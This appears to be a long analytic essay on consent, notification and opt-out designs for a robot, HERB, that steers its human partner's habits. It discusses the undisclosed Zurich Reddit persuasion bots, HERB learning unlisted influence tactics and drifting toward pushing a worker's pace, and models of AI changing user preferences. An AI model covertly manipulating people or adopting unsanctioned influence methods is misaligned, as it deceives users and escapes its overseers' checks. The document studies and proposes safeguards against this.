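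A partner who is told that the tests happen only in open rooms can yield there and hold firm elsewhere. But if HERB disagrees six times a session in open rooms, and only two of those disagreements are tests, then to skew the test results the partner also has to yield on the four real ones. The owner can accept some distortion in the results in return for an honest agreement.

The precedent is weaker where the person depends on the deceiver. Miller and colleagues were particularly troubled by a study of 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome, in which the women's usual doctor misled them about painkillers. Miller's group thought a different doctor should have done it. A warehouse worker depends on an employer in a similar way, so someone other than the employer should check what the tests involve.

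### Consent after the fact

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI bots on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They did not get users' consent beforehand or disclose the bots' identity, intent or methods. The forum had 3.8 million members, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Over four months the bots posted 1,783 comments, and The Decoder reports that the version that tailored its arguments to each user did best, with a success rate of 18%. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator complained that bots had claimed to be a Black man and a survivor of sexual assault.

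The researchers eventually told the moderators, who argued with them for more than a month before telling everyone else on the forum. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the moderators said the researchers had also changed the design without a formal ethics review. The moderators filed a complaint asking the university to advise against publication and to review how it had approved the study. The university first responded that the project yielded important insights and that its risks were minimal, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

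According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" before it began and recommended changes, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was issuing formal legal demands against the researchers, who decided not to publish. The committee now plans stricter reviews. It also plans to coordinate more with the communities that researchers study, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

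The researchers could probably have used authorized deception, asking for volunteers willing to receive some replies from an AI that was trying to change their minds, without saying which replies. That would have made the experiment somewhat less realistic, since volunteers read more suspiciously. As another option, the moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed.

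Telling people about an experiment afterwards doesn't supply the missing consent. Um argues that once the experiment is over, a participant can understand, tolerate or forgive it, but can no longer decline to take part. Researchers also can't defend themselves by saying most people wouldn't have minded. Two of the 47 people in Goo and colleagues' survey would not have joined if they had known the details, and the other 45 can't consent for them. Miller and colleagues compare debriefing, in which researchers explain a deception once it is over, to compensation for negligence, which the victim should get but which doesn't cancel the wrong.

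Debriefing still matters because people need accurate beliefs about what happened to them, but it may not undo the effects. *Unringing the bell* reports a successful debriefing after researchers gave people false memories, while *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* warns that researchers' trust in debriefing may be unjustified. Debriefing can correct a partner's belief that HERB is unable to move backwards, but it can't make them stop turning tables clockwise, so the owner should also offer practice with the steering off.

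### Partners who want to be pushed

Some partners want HERB to overrule them. Suppose a partner with a bad back expects to be tired by the fifteenth table and to say "just lift it". They ask HERB in advance to refuse any lift they begin with a bent spine, even if they say that.

Such an arrangement is called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) raise the idea for AI in a single sentence. They ask whether an AI tutor or caregiver should ever override its user for the user's own good, and suggest that competent users could have the option of allowing it.

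Psychiatry has the most experience with these contracts. A person with bipolar disorder, for example, can agree while well to be treated during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a member of the treatment team signs too, and that the person can't revoke the directive in the circumstances it covers. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* mentions an author, Singh, who would go further and readily sign a directive allowing doctors to medicate him covertly, which is close to consenting to hidden steering.

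The usual justification for a self-binding directive is that a person in crisis has temporarily lost the capacity to decide, so their earlier decision should stand. This loss is hard to prove at the time, and *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies that difficulty as the main concern about treating people early in an episode. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that many proposed contracts would bind people who are most likely still legally competent when they resist.

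HERB's partner is in that second position. They are tired by the fifteenth table, but they are still competent to say how they want to lift. They may also have learned something since signing, such as that HERB mistakes a twisted shirt for a bent spine. So it isn't obvious that their decision in the morning should override the one they make in the afternoon.

A weaker contract avoids most of this problem. HERB could refuse the lift at first and accept a change of mind only after the partner has put the table down and waited a minute. The delay keeps the partner from acting on impulse but still lets them correct a mistake. The delay must never apply to an order to stop, because a partner who wants HERB to push harder has a reason to make giving in difficult but not to make stopping difficult.

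The partner must also be the one who asks for the arrangement. The throughput robot's owner could offer workers a contract to "help you keep to your target pace", and workers who needed the job might sign. Ulysses asked to be tied up, and his crew gained nothing from it, whereas here the owner would be proposing the contract and benefiting from it.

### An agreement for thirty sessions

The following agreement is specific about HERB's aim and methods, and uses authorized deception only for the tests.

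> 1. HERB will try to get you to turn tables so that it faces the door, because its sensor can see the doorway only from that position. It will not try to change anything else about how you work.
> 2. HERB may tell you which way to turn. It may also refuse to turn a table your way, up to three times per table. It keeps an estimate of how readily you change direction and uses it to decide when to give in.
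> 3. On up to two tables a session, always in an open room, HERB will disagree with you purely to test what you do. We won't tell you at the time which disagreements are tests. We will not mislead you about anything else.
> 4. HERB may not use any other method. In particular, it may not move faster or slower depending on which way you turn, compare you with other workers, or refuse to move on stairs.
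> 5. If you say "yellow", the tests will stop for the day. If you say "red", HERB will take the weight and stand still. You can end this agreement at any time, without giving a reason, by telling the workers' safety representative. You will then work with a colleague or a robot that doesn't steer, for the same pay.
> 6. Your supervisor will not see HERB's estimate. We will not copy it to another robot, and we will delete it when this agreement ends.
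> 7. This agreement ends after thirty sessions or three months, whichever comes first. It ends immediately if we change what HERB is rewarded for or give it a new method.
> 8. After every tenth session, and whenever the agreement ends, the safety representative will show you which disagreements were tests and how your turning has changed. You can then carry tables for two sessions with the steering off before deciding whether to sign again.
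> 9. If you request it, HERB will also refuse a lift when your back is bent. You can overrule it by putting the table down and waiting one minute. "Red" still works immediately.

The agreement permits at most 60 tests in 600 tables. It takes about two minutes to read, and the owner should demonstrate a refusal and both safewords before the partner signs. Ten sessions is a long wait for an explanation of a test, but daily explanations would teach the partner to spot the next one. An owner who would rather give up the tests than delay the explanations can delete the agreement's third item, but HERB will then take longer to estimate α.

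### When HERB learns a new method

Suppose that by session twelve HERB has learned that people switch to its direction sooner if it moves a little more slowly whenever they turn the table their own way. This is the delay that changed Ben's mind, and the fourth item of the agreement forbids it. But HERB's planner only chooses speeds and directions and doesn't label a slower speed as a method of influence, so the owner could break the agreement without knowing it.

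The owner can look for the delay in HERB's logs. If it adds 0.3 seconds to lifts whose duration normally varies by about a second (one standard deviation), the owner needs about 175 lifts in each direction for an 80% chance of detecting it. A partner who turns each way equally often provides ten of each per session, so checking one partner would take about 18 sessions, by which time the habit has probably formed. If the owner pooled the logs of ten partners, two sessions each would be enough. The check is therefore much more useful to an owner with many robots than to one with a single HERB.

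This check also finds only what someone thought to measure. HERB might learn to stand where turning clockwise is more comfortable, and the check would miss this if nobody had measured where HERB stands. A more general check would be to run the baseline agent in the same rooms, compare everything in the logs, and ask the engineers to explain any difference the agreement doesn't mention. If HERB can't learn safely within the listed methods, the owner should freeze its policy for the thirty sessions.

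### When the aim drifts

The agreement ends under the seventh item if the owner openly changes HERB's reward from getting tables out safely to moving more of them. Slow drift in HERB's behavior is harder to catch. If the reward has always been slightly higher for finishing sooner, HERB may learn that a faster partner increases its reward and begin to influence its partner's pace, even though no one has changed the reward.

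For this reason, the first item describes HERB's aim as a change in the partner's behavior. If it had said that HERB would "help the team work efficiently", the agreement would have covered the faster pace, and the partner would have had no grounds for complaint. With the narrower wording, a rising pace is a warning sign that anyone can check for. The partner may be the last to notice, because going from 20 tables a shift to 24 over a month adds only about one table per shift each week.

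Earp and colleagues recommend that companies regularly ask users what role they think an AI system is playing, to catch drift early. The safety representative could ask HERB's partner "What is the robot trying to get you to do?" and compare the answer with the first item. If the partner mentions speed, someone should look into it, but a partner who doesn't mention it may not have noticed the change.

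### When the partner changes

Someone who signed in session one may, by session twenty, have hurt a shoulder for reasons unrelated to HERB, so that three refusals per table now mean holding the weight for longer than is safe. The agreement lets them leave, but they have to connect the pain with the refusals and then decide to go. An owner could reduce that burden by suspending the steering whenever a partner reports an injury and asking for consent again when they recover.

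HERB may also have changed what its partners prefer. A partner who has come to prefer turning tables clockwise will probably sign again, but the new signature, like Ben's approval, may partly result from the steering. The two sessions without steering help because they let the partner try the old way without resistance. But two sessions are few compared with thirty, and if the old way feels awkward after so long, the partner may never find out whether it was worse or just unfamiliar.

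Partners may also forget what they agreed to. By session twenty, a partner may remember signing something about the robot but not that they can say "yellow", or that some of the disagreements are tests. Their agreement is still in effect, but they can't use a right they've forgotten, and the agreement provides no reminders between debriefings.

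## Telling the partner while steering happens

Ongoing notification means telling the partner during the work that steering is taking place. A partner who has forgotten the safewords by session twenty needs a reminder, but each notice takes some attention, and people attend less to a notice the more often they get it. The designer has to decide when HERB should give a notice, what it should contain, how to get it to someone holding a table, and whether to ask for an answer.

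### Six hundred notices or four

Nobody could follow a separate notice for each of HERB's 1,800 steering choices. If HERB instead treated its choices about each table as a single steering move and announced each move, it would give 600 notices over thirty sessions of 20 tables each.

HERB could also give a notice at the start of each session or at set times, such as the start of an eight-hour shift and every three hours after that. Or it could give one only the first time it uses each method. The agreement allows spoken directions, refusals, tests and, if the partner asks for them, refusals of lifts with a bent back, which makes four notices. A method outside the agreement would need a new signature, so a notice wouldn't be enough.

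| What triggers a notice | Notices in thirty sessions | Length of each | Total time | What the partner may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every steering move | 600 | 3 seconds | 30 minutes | Little, if they are still listening |
| The clock | 90 | 3 seconds | 4.5 minutes | Whatever HERB does between notices |
| The start of a session | 30 | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | Which tables HERB steers |
| First use of a method | 4 | 1 minute | 4 minutes | Heavier use of an old method |

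The lengths are guesses, but they show that time isn't the main problem. Even 600 notices take only a minute per shift.

The four notices about methods would miss the change if HERB kept to refusals but made far more of them. To catch that, the owner could base a notice on the size of HERB's influence. Suppose a partner turns half the tables HERB's way in a few sessions with the baseline agent, and HERB later gives a notice whenever that share reaches 70% in a session. A partner who hasn't changed would reach 14 of 20 tables by chance about once in 17 sessions. Averaging over the last five sessions makes false alarms very rare, but if the partner's share suddenly jumped to 80%, the notice would come about four sessions later.

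### How quickly people stop paying attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it by showing computer security warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day, five days in a row. Each warning appeared four times a day. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell with repetition, and an eye tracker showed that people looked at fewer points on each image, 7.4 on the fifth day compared with 9.1 on the first. Attention only partly recovered overnight.

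*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, another scanning study, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a large drop in visual processing as early as the second time people saw a warning. Anderson, Vance and colleagues concluded from similar scans that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. If so, an owner won't achieve much by telling partners to pay more attention to HERB's notices.

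Vance and colleagues also tested whether habituation changes what people do. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own phones. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and used a quiz to check that they knew the list. Students who reviewed too many dangerous apps could lose their course credit. At the start, students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

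These students each saw about five warnings a day, or 71 over the three weeks. A HERB that announced every steering move would make 20 announcements a session. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning cut the odds of rejecting a dangerous app by about 2.7%, and a break of a day or more roughly doubled them, though the evidence for the break's effect is borderline.

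If partners responded to HERB's notices as the students did to warnings, they would heed only about 35% of notices by the end of session five, after hearing a hundred. With one notice per session and a night's rest before each, they would heed the thirtieth about as often as the students heeded their first warning. The comparison is loose, and both estimates are probably too high, because the students had to make a decision at each warning and could lose credit for a wrong one, whereas a partner can ignore HERB's notices with no obvious penalty.

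### Reaching someone with their hands full

A person backing through a doorway can't read a screen or tap a button. They can hear speech if no forklift is passing, but their supervisor can hear it too, and under the agreement the supervisor must not learn HERB's estimate. A light at HERB's end of the table is private enough and takes almost no effort to see. A buzz through the tabletop reaches the partner's hands at once, but HERB also steers by moving the table, so a buzz strong enough to turn the table clockwise would push the partner.

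Warehouses are already full of beeps and flashing lights, and people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, according to *The Fog of Warnings*. This can happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Three experiments, two of them outside the laboratory, showed that the effect is weaker when warnings look different from notifications or when people interact with them differently. The buzz therefore has an advantage over another beep, as long as nothing else in the warehouse buzzes.

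Changing the notice each time would slow habituation, as it did for the students. But during a lift the partner has to recognize the signal in under a second, which is harder if the signal keeps changing. HERB could vary what it says at the start of a session and use the same signal for every lift.

Deciding what to tell the partner is harder than deciding how to deliver it. A light that means "steering is on" leaves out the direction, and chatbot notices that left out the direction had no detectable effect. But if HERB says "I'm trying to get you to turn clockwise" in the middle of a lift, the notice is almost the same as the spoken command that got everyone in the table experiment to switch.

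Giving a reason causes a different problem. If HERB said it was refusing because it wanted to face the door, that would be false whenever the refusal was a test. The agreement permits that deception, but there is no need to add to it. A light that means only "HERB is holding out on purpose" is accurate for both tests and ordinary refusals, without revealing which is which. The partner can learn the direction and the reason before the session, when they have time to think about them.

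### What the law requires

Several laws now require notices telling people that they are dealing with an AI, but these notices don't disclose what the AI is trying to do. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires this notice by the first interaction at the latest. No notice is required where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 left this duty unchanged.

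The European Commission explains in its FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, that the duty covers only genuine two-way exchanges in which the AI itself communicates with a person. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. HERB's maker could probably rely on the exception, although the Commission wants it read narrowly.

Another part of Article 50 comes a little closer to method disclosure. Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. But according to the Commission's answers, they don't have to explain the system's purpose, so a customer might learn that a shop's robot reads faces without learning that it does so to decide when to push a sale.

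New York requires repeated notices for AI companions, which are systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship with the user. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), at the start of an interaction, the operator must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This opening notice is required no more than once a day, but the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity.

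The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. Bots used only for a business's operations are exempt. On 31 August 2026, the state Assembly passed a bill to amend the section containing these reminders (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). Ten days later, Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported that the governor had signed child-safety bills that include limits on chatbot sessions. Operators should therefore check the 2025 wording against the current code.

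There is little direct evidence on whether three-hourly reminders help. The closest comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which tested a banner that stayed on the screen throughout the chat. The AI label didn't change how persuasive the chatbot was, and it barely affected how warmly people felt toward it. The data rule out a change of more than about 5 points on a 100-point scale. But these people had exchanged a few messages about policy, and nearly all of them already knew the chatbot was an AI. A teenager three hours into a conversation with a companion might react quite differently. The reminder could interrupt the user's absorption in the conversation, or it could hurt someone who has nobody else to talk to. California's suggestion of a break may do more than the statement that the chatbot is an AI, because it gives the user something to do.

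An owner who followed these laws exactly would tell HERB's partner that HERB is a machine. The EU's rules on political advertising, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose as a template for persuasive AI, may be a better model. They require advertisements to name their sponsor and, if someone has used personal data to target them, to explain the main parameters and logic of the targeting. The equivalent for HERB would be a notice of who benefits from the steering and how HERB uses its record of the partner's choices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a disclosure of purpose can mislead because it depends on what the organization chooses to report, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

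### When the notice does the steering

Tracking permission banners on European websites are the standard example of consent fatigue, in which people stop engaging with requests for consent because they get too many. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues varied the banner on a German shopping website and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. About 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything when the boxes that allowed tracking were already ticked, but fewer than 0.1% did when they had to tick the boxes themselves.

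The banner's position also mattered. 37% of visitors clicked on it when it was in the bottom-left corner, compared with about 3% when it was a bar across the top. In a small follow-up survey, everyone who said they had clicked because the banner was in the way had seen it at the bottom or on the left. So a high response rate may show only that a notice is annoying. Utz and colleagues think that most banners offer too few or too many options, which makes the choice seem meaningless and encourages people to click whatever closes the banner. Their experiment doesn't show this becoming a habit, because most visitors looked at only one page of the site.

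If HERB asks "All right if I hold out on this one?" while the partner is holding up the table, the partner may say "yes" only because it is the quickest way to end the conversation. Notices during a lift should therefore not ask for an answer, and HERB shouldn't treat a grunt as permission. The partner can still use the safewords.

An agent or its owner can steer the partner even with a notice that makes no request, by choosing its words, timing or channel for their effect on the partner. Suppose HERB's planner controls when to announce a refusal, and learns that partners give in sooner if the announcement comes as their arms begin to tire. The announcement is then another way of insisting, even if it is true.

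The owner can prevent this by keeping notices out of the planner's control, with fixed words and fixed times. The workers' safety representative would be a better person than the owner to choose the words, because an owner who tests ten accurate versions and keeps the one that gets the most people to switch is still steering the workers. HERB could also learn to plan around fixed notices, for example by insisting less in the minutes after one, so the owner should check the logs for that pattern.

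A fixed light could gain unintended influence. After fifty tables, a partner may have learned that the light means HERB won't move for a while, and may start turning the table as soon as it comes on. That would raise their α, perhaps from 0.4 to 0.7. They might keep responding to the light long after they have stopped thinking about its message. The owner could look for this by comparing partners who see the light with partners who only get a report at the end of the session.

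That change wouldn't necessarily be bad, because the partner knows something true about HERB and avoids a wait. But an owner who introduced the light to protect people from HERB's influence should know if the light has increased that influence.

### A summary after each session

Medical researchers have a model for consent that people can keep revising. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley et al., 2014) describes an online system for people who have given samples or data to a biobank. Participants can give broad consent, ask the biobank to approach them about each study, or set different rules for different kinds of research. They can change these choices at any time and withdraw from research they object to without leaving the biobank. They can also choose how often the biobank contacts them and pause updates if they are ill.

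Critics objected that people would have to consent repeatedly and would tire of it. Kaye and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to be left alone can give broad consent and stop the updates. This is a good answer for people who use the settings, but many may not. In the cookie experiment, when all the boxes were already ticked, only about 7% of visitors unticked some categories.

Kaye and colleagues cite a survey in which 69% of 203 patients wanted to take part in biobank studies, but people who want to take part may not be willing to manage a page of preferences for years. They expect the system to recover the costs of installation and staff training in the long run, but they left a detailed comparison of costs and benefits until more systems were in use. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* notes that long and complex consent information is hard to understand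 and can lead people to withdraw, which is a reason to keep each renewal short.

HERB's partner could renew or change their permission at the end of each session, sitting down, with a summary like this one:

> Today HERB refused your turn on 7 of 20 tables, and you changed direction on 5 of them. In your first session it refused on 9, and you changed direction on 2 of them. HERB used no new methods. Do you want tests on or off next session? Should HERB be allowed up to 3, 2, 1 or 0 refusals per table?

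At half a minute each, thirty summaries take 15 minutes. Unlike notices during lifts, they also show how far the partner has shifted since the first session. Someone who reads that they now give in on five tables out of seven, up from two out of nine, can ask whether they have come to agree with HERB or have just stopped arguing. The summary shouldn't identify the tests, which still have to stay undisclosed until the explanation after every tenth session.

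A summary comes after the session, so the partner can use it to change the next session but not the one it describes. They still need "yellow" and "red" to stop anything during a lift. The summary also covers only what the owner measures. If nobody measured the delay that changed Ben's mind, his summary would look the same as Ana's.

The summary's wording can also steer the partner. "Great teamwork! You and HERB agreed on 18 tables" would be accurate but would make giving in sound like an achievement. The summary should compare the partner only with their own earlier sessions and use the same neutral sentences whether the numbers rise or fall. People will get used to it like any other notice, so it should list changes first, and a partner who is bored with daily summaries should be able to get one a week.

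In the dynamic consent system that Kaye and colleagues describe, each person's preferences also stay attached to their data in encrypted form, so anyone who receives the data also receives the limits on its use. HERB's estimate of α could carry a similar label, "only for deciding when to insist on facing the door". The throughput robot then couldn't use the estimate, as long as its software obeyed the label. But a biobank shares data with outside researchers, whereas here one owner might control both robots and could remove the label. The safety representative would therefore need to hold the encryption key.

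Over the thirty sessions, the partner would probably learn more from four notices about methods and a summary after each session than from 600 announcements, and would be free to watch the doorway. The settings at the bottom of the summary need as much care as the numbers above them, because most partners will probably keep the defaults, such as tests turned on and a limit of three refusals.

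## Letting the partner opt out

Under an opt-out arrangement, HERB steers by default and the partner can switch the steering off. Partners who are content can ignore the switch, so this takes them less effort than signing an agreement or reading a daily summary. But partners who never notice the switch will be steered too. The designer also has to decide what "off" means, because a robot holding one end of a table affects the person at the other end even when the steering is switched off.

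### How firmly defaults hold

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from organ donation. Opt-out countries count every adult as a donor after death unless they have refused, while opt-in countries count only people who have signed up. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2003 comparison of 11 European countries, in which consent rates averaged 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in countries.

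The 98% figure includes everyone who did nothing, so it shows how rarely people leave a default but not how many organs hospitals receive. Dallacker and colleagues tracked actual donations in five countries that switched from opt-in to opt-out, the only five of 39 opt-out countries for which they had suitable data. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the default. Their best estimate was that the switch itself reduced the odds by 1.7%, with an interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise.

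An earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020), was more favorable to opt-out. It found higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation, though it called the default one factor among many. Dallacker and colleagues object that earlier studies of countries that switched did not account for trends already under way. *Crowding out effects of opt-out defaults* also found only a nonsignificant rise in deceased donors. The University of Nottingham's *Opt-out organ donation policies are reducing the amount of living donors* (2025) describes data from 24 countries suggesting that fewer living people donate under opt-out, which could leave the overall supply no better.

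One reason opt-out defaults raise donor registration more than they raise transplant numbers is that doctors in many opt-out countries still need the family's permission. In a warehouse, no third party has to approve the steering, and HERB steers unless the partner turns it off, so the default would probably matter more for steering than for transplants.

### How many people switch personalization off

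Online platforms are a closer comparison because they also adapt to each user. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025). *Contesting personalized recommender systems* reports a survey of 6,217 people in six countries, in which about 20% said they would opt out of personalized recommendations.

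It is unclear how many users switch. Fabbri (2026) notes in *Ineffective by design* that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for contractors to find out how often they do. The available figures for other optional settings are very low. According to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring risk*, internal documents from Meta and TikTok show that often fewer than 2% of minors used tools such as screen-time limits. In 2024, 1.5% of TikTok users turned on screen-time breaks.

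More people refuse when asked. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking people for advertising. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as effectively a move from opt-out to opt-in. Under the old setting, 25–30% of users had limited ad tracking, according to AppsFlyer, a company that measures advertising. About half of the people who see the question now consent, according to AppsFlyer data reported by CMOtech UK. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people, but they suggest that many who had left tracking on would have refused if asked.

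Low use of an opt-out can also result from bad design. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled on a complaint by the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom about Facebook and Instagram. Users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them or moved to another section. The alternative feed also lacked some functions. The court held that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue", and it ordered Meta to make the choice last. Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* reports that Dutch users can now keep a chronological feed. An appeal court upheld the order in March 2026, and Fabbri reports that Meta has since gone to the Dutch Supreme Court. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has filed a similar complaint about YouTube.

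A switch on HERB could fail in the same ways. It might reset overnight or when HERB enters another room, or it might also turn off something useful, such as warnings about obstacles in the doorway.

### What silence shows

A partner who leaves the steering on may like it, not care, not know about the switch, or worry that the supervisor will see them turn it off. The owner can't tell these reasons apart just by seeing that the steering is still on, but could learn something by varying the default. In an invented example, half the new workers get a HERB with the steering on and half get one with it off. In the first group 90% leave it on, while 30% of the second group turn it on.

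If the two groups are alike and nobody changes the setting just to defy the default, 30% of workers would choose steering under either default and 10% would reject it under either. The other 60% keep whichever setting they are given. So two-thirds of the workers who seemed to agree to steering by not opting out would also have kept a default of no steering.

Not opting out is better evidence of consent when people have tried both settings and can change them privately and without penalty. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes users who turned personalization off and later turned it back on because the unpersonalized feed was less relevant and engaging. A designer can learn much more from their choice to keep personalization than from the inaction of someone who never opened the settings.

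HERB's partner could make that kind of choice after two sessions with the steering on and two with it off. The owner could then ask which they prefer, without preselecting an answer. Asking takes ten seconds and the work lasts thirty sessions, so the owner has little excuse for treating silence as consent. An off switch is still worth having so that people can leave an arrangement they have agreed to, but it doesn't replace asking them.

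### What HERB does when it isn't steering

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence by comparing an AI system with an "inaction policy", under which the system does nothing. This is hard to apply to HERB, because if HERB holds still the table stays where it is, and if it lets go the table falls. Sagheb and colleagues mention that some robotics researchers instead check whether people behave differently when the robot is absent. But without HERB, the partner has to carry the table with somebody else, who will influence them too.

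The designer therefore has to choose a baseline agent that still carries tables, then compare the behavior of similar partners when they work with it and when they work with the version of HERB that steers them.

One natural reading of "off" is a HERB that plans each table as though it were the last, ignoring how what its partner learns will affect later tables. With the payoffs used earlier, this HERB would still insist, because getting the partner to switch is often worthwhile for the current table alone. It gives in after two refusals, which push its estimate of α below the break-even point. The steering HERB tries a third time because a partner who switches now will probably save time on hundreds of later tables.

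Another candidate is for HERB to always follow the partner's lead. This puts no pressure on the partner, but it still teaches them that HERB gives way, as people in the hallway experiment learned. A partner whose first guess was wrong will also practice the worse turn on every table. If a new partner doesn't know which way to turn and waits for HERB, neither will move.

The third possibility is a fixed policy that the owner announces, such as "HERB starts by turning to face the door, and goes along with you if you disagree once". The partner can anticipate it, and anyone can check it. But somebody has to choose the policy, and they could choose one in which HERB never gives way. Announcing that policy would not make it reasonable to call HERB "off".

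The table shows what each choice would mean for partners who start out turning the other way and have an α of 0.4.

| HERB's behavior | Most disagreements on the first table | Partners who switch | Steering HERB's influence against this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | 3 | 78% | – |
| Ignores later learning | 2 | 64% | 14 points |
| Follows the announced policy | 1 | 40% | 38 points |
| Follows the partner | 0 | 0% | 78 points |

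The same steering therefore has an influence of 14, 38 or 78 percentage points, depending on what "off" means. An owner who wants to report a small influence will prefer the baseline that ignores later learning. The model is a simplification, since some people would switch by themselves even if HERB always followed, and some who knew the announced policy would refuse once to get their way. But the influence would still depend on the baseline, so the owner should describe the baseline whenever they report the influence.

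### What to aim for when preferences can change

Even if the goal were to do what the partner wants, HERB might still need a baseline, because what the partner wants may depend on what HERB has done.

Carroll and colleagues represent this with a model in which θ stands for everything that affects how a person judges the AI's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them and rates the first at −100, but seeing it changes him so that he rates each later one at +100. If the system's score is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, it is zero after two steps and positive from the third onward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have much the same objective.

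They compare eight goals that such a system might have, and find a flaw in each of them.

| Goal | Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It favors making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is fine if they approve afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
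| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them become anything better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not change how their preferences develop | Often the AI can do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Some influence pays off immediately, as clickbait does |
| Privileged reward | That of one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose them |
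| ParetoUD | Everyone the person might become, all of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Often the AI can do nothing |

Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can still change those preferences, even though it seems the safest way to avoid influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI system that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, but once he is a poet, he will hate being one. The system will keep encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

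The possible meanings of "off" have similar drawbacks. A HERB that plans one table at a time is shortsighted, like the myopic system, and its planning can still favor insisting. A HERB that always follows its partner can keep them in their first habit, much as a system that serves initial preferences can. If HERB follows an announced policy, its owner has decided what is good for the partner.

Planning further ahead can make things worse. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which an AI can permanently change a person. They prove that a system maximizing real-time reward will have a reason to cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person's ratings would be higher on average in the long run. HERB's reward comes from the tables, not from its partner's ratings, but the arithmetic is similar. Three failed attempts to change a partner's direction lose about 0.11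 of a table's value, while a partner who switches for good adds 0.2 to every table afterwards, so over 600 tables HERB has a strong reason to keep trying.

The last goal in the table, ParetoUD, is too strict for running a warehouse, but it suggests which kinds of steering could reasonably be on by default. Under it, the partner must be at least as well off as with the baseline, judged both by what they value in session one and by what they may value by session thirty. Steering toward the door might meet this standard if the partner cares mainly about getting tables out safely. The throughput robot doesn't, because the person who starts the job doesn't want a sore back for the same pay, even if they later take pride in the pace. Its owner should need that person's explicit consent before turning the steering on.

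### Opting out after the habit has formed

Suppose a partner has learned to turn tables HERB's way by session fifteen and then switches the steering off. If "off" means that HERB follows the partner, the logs will show no disagreements, but the table will still end up facing the door every time because the partner now turns it that way.

Switching HERB off stops it from influencing the partner further, but the influence it has already had probably remains, as the repeated table trials suggest. To measure what remains, the owner has to compare this partner with people who have only worked with the baseline agent. Comparing the partner's sessions before and after the switch would wrongly suggest that the steering had no effect.

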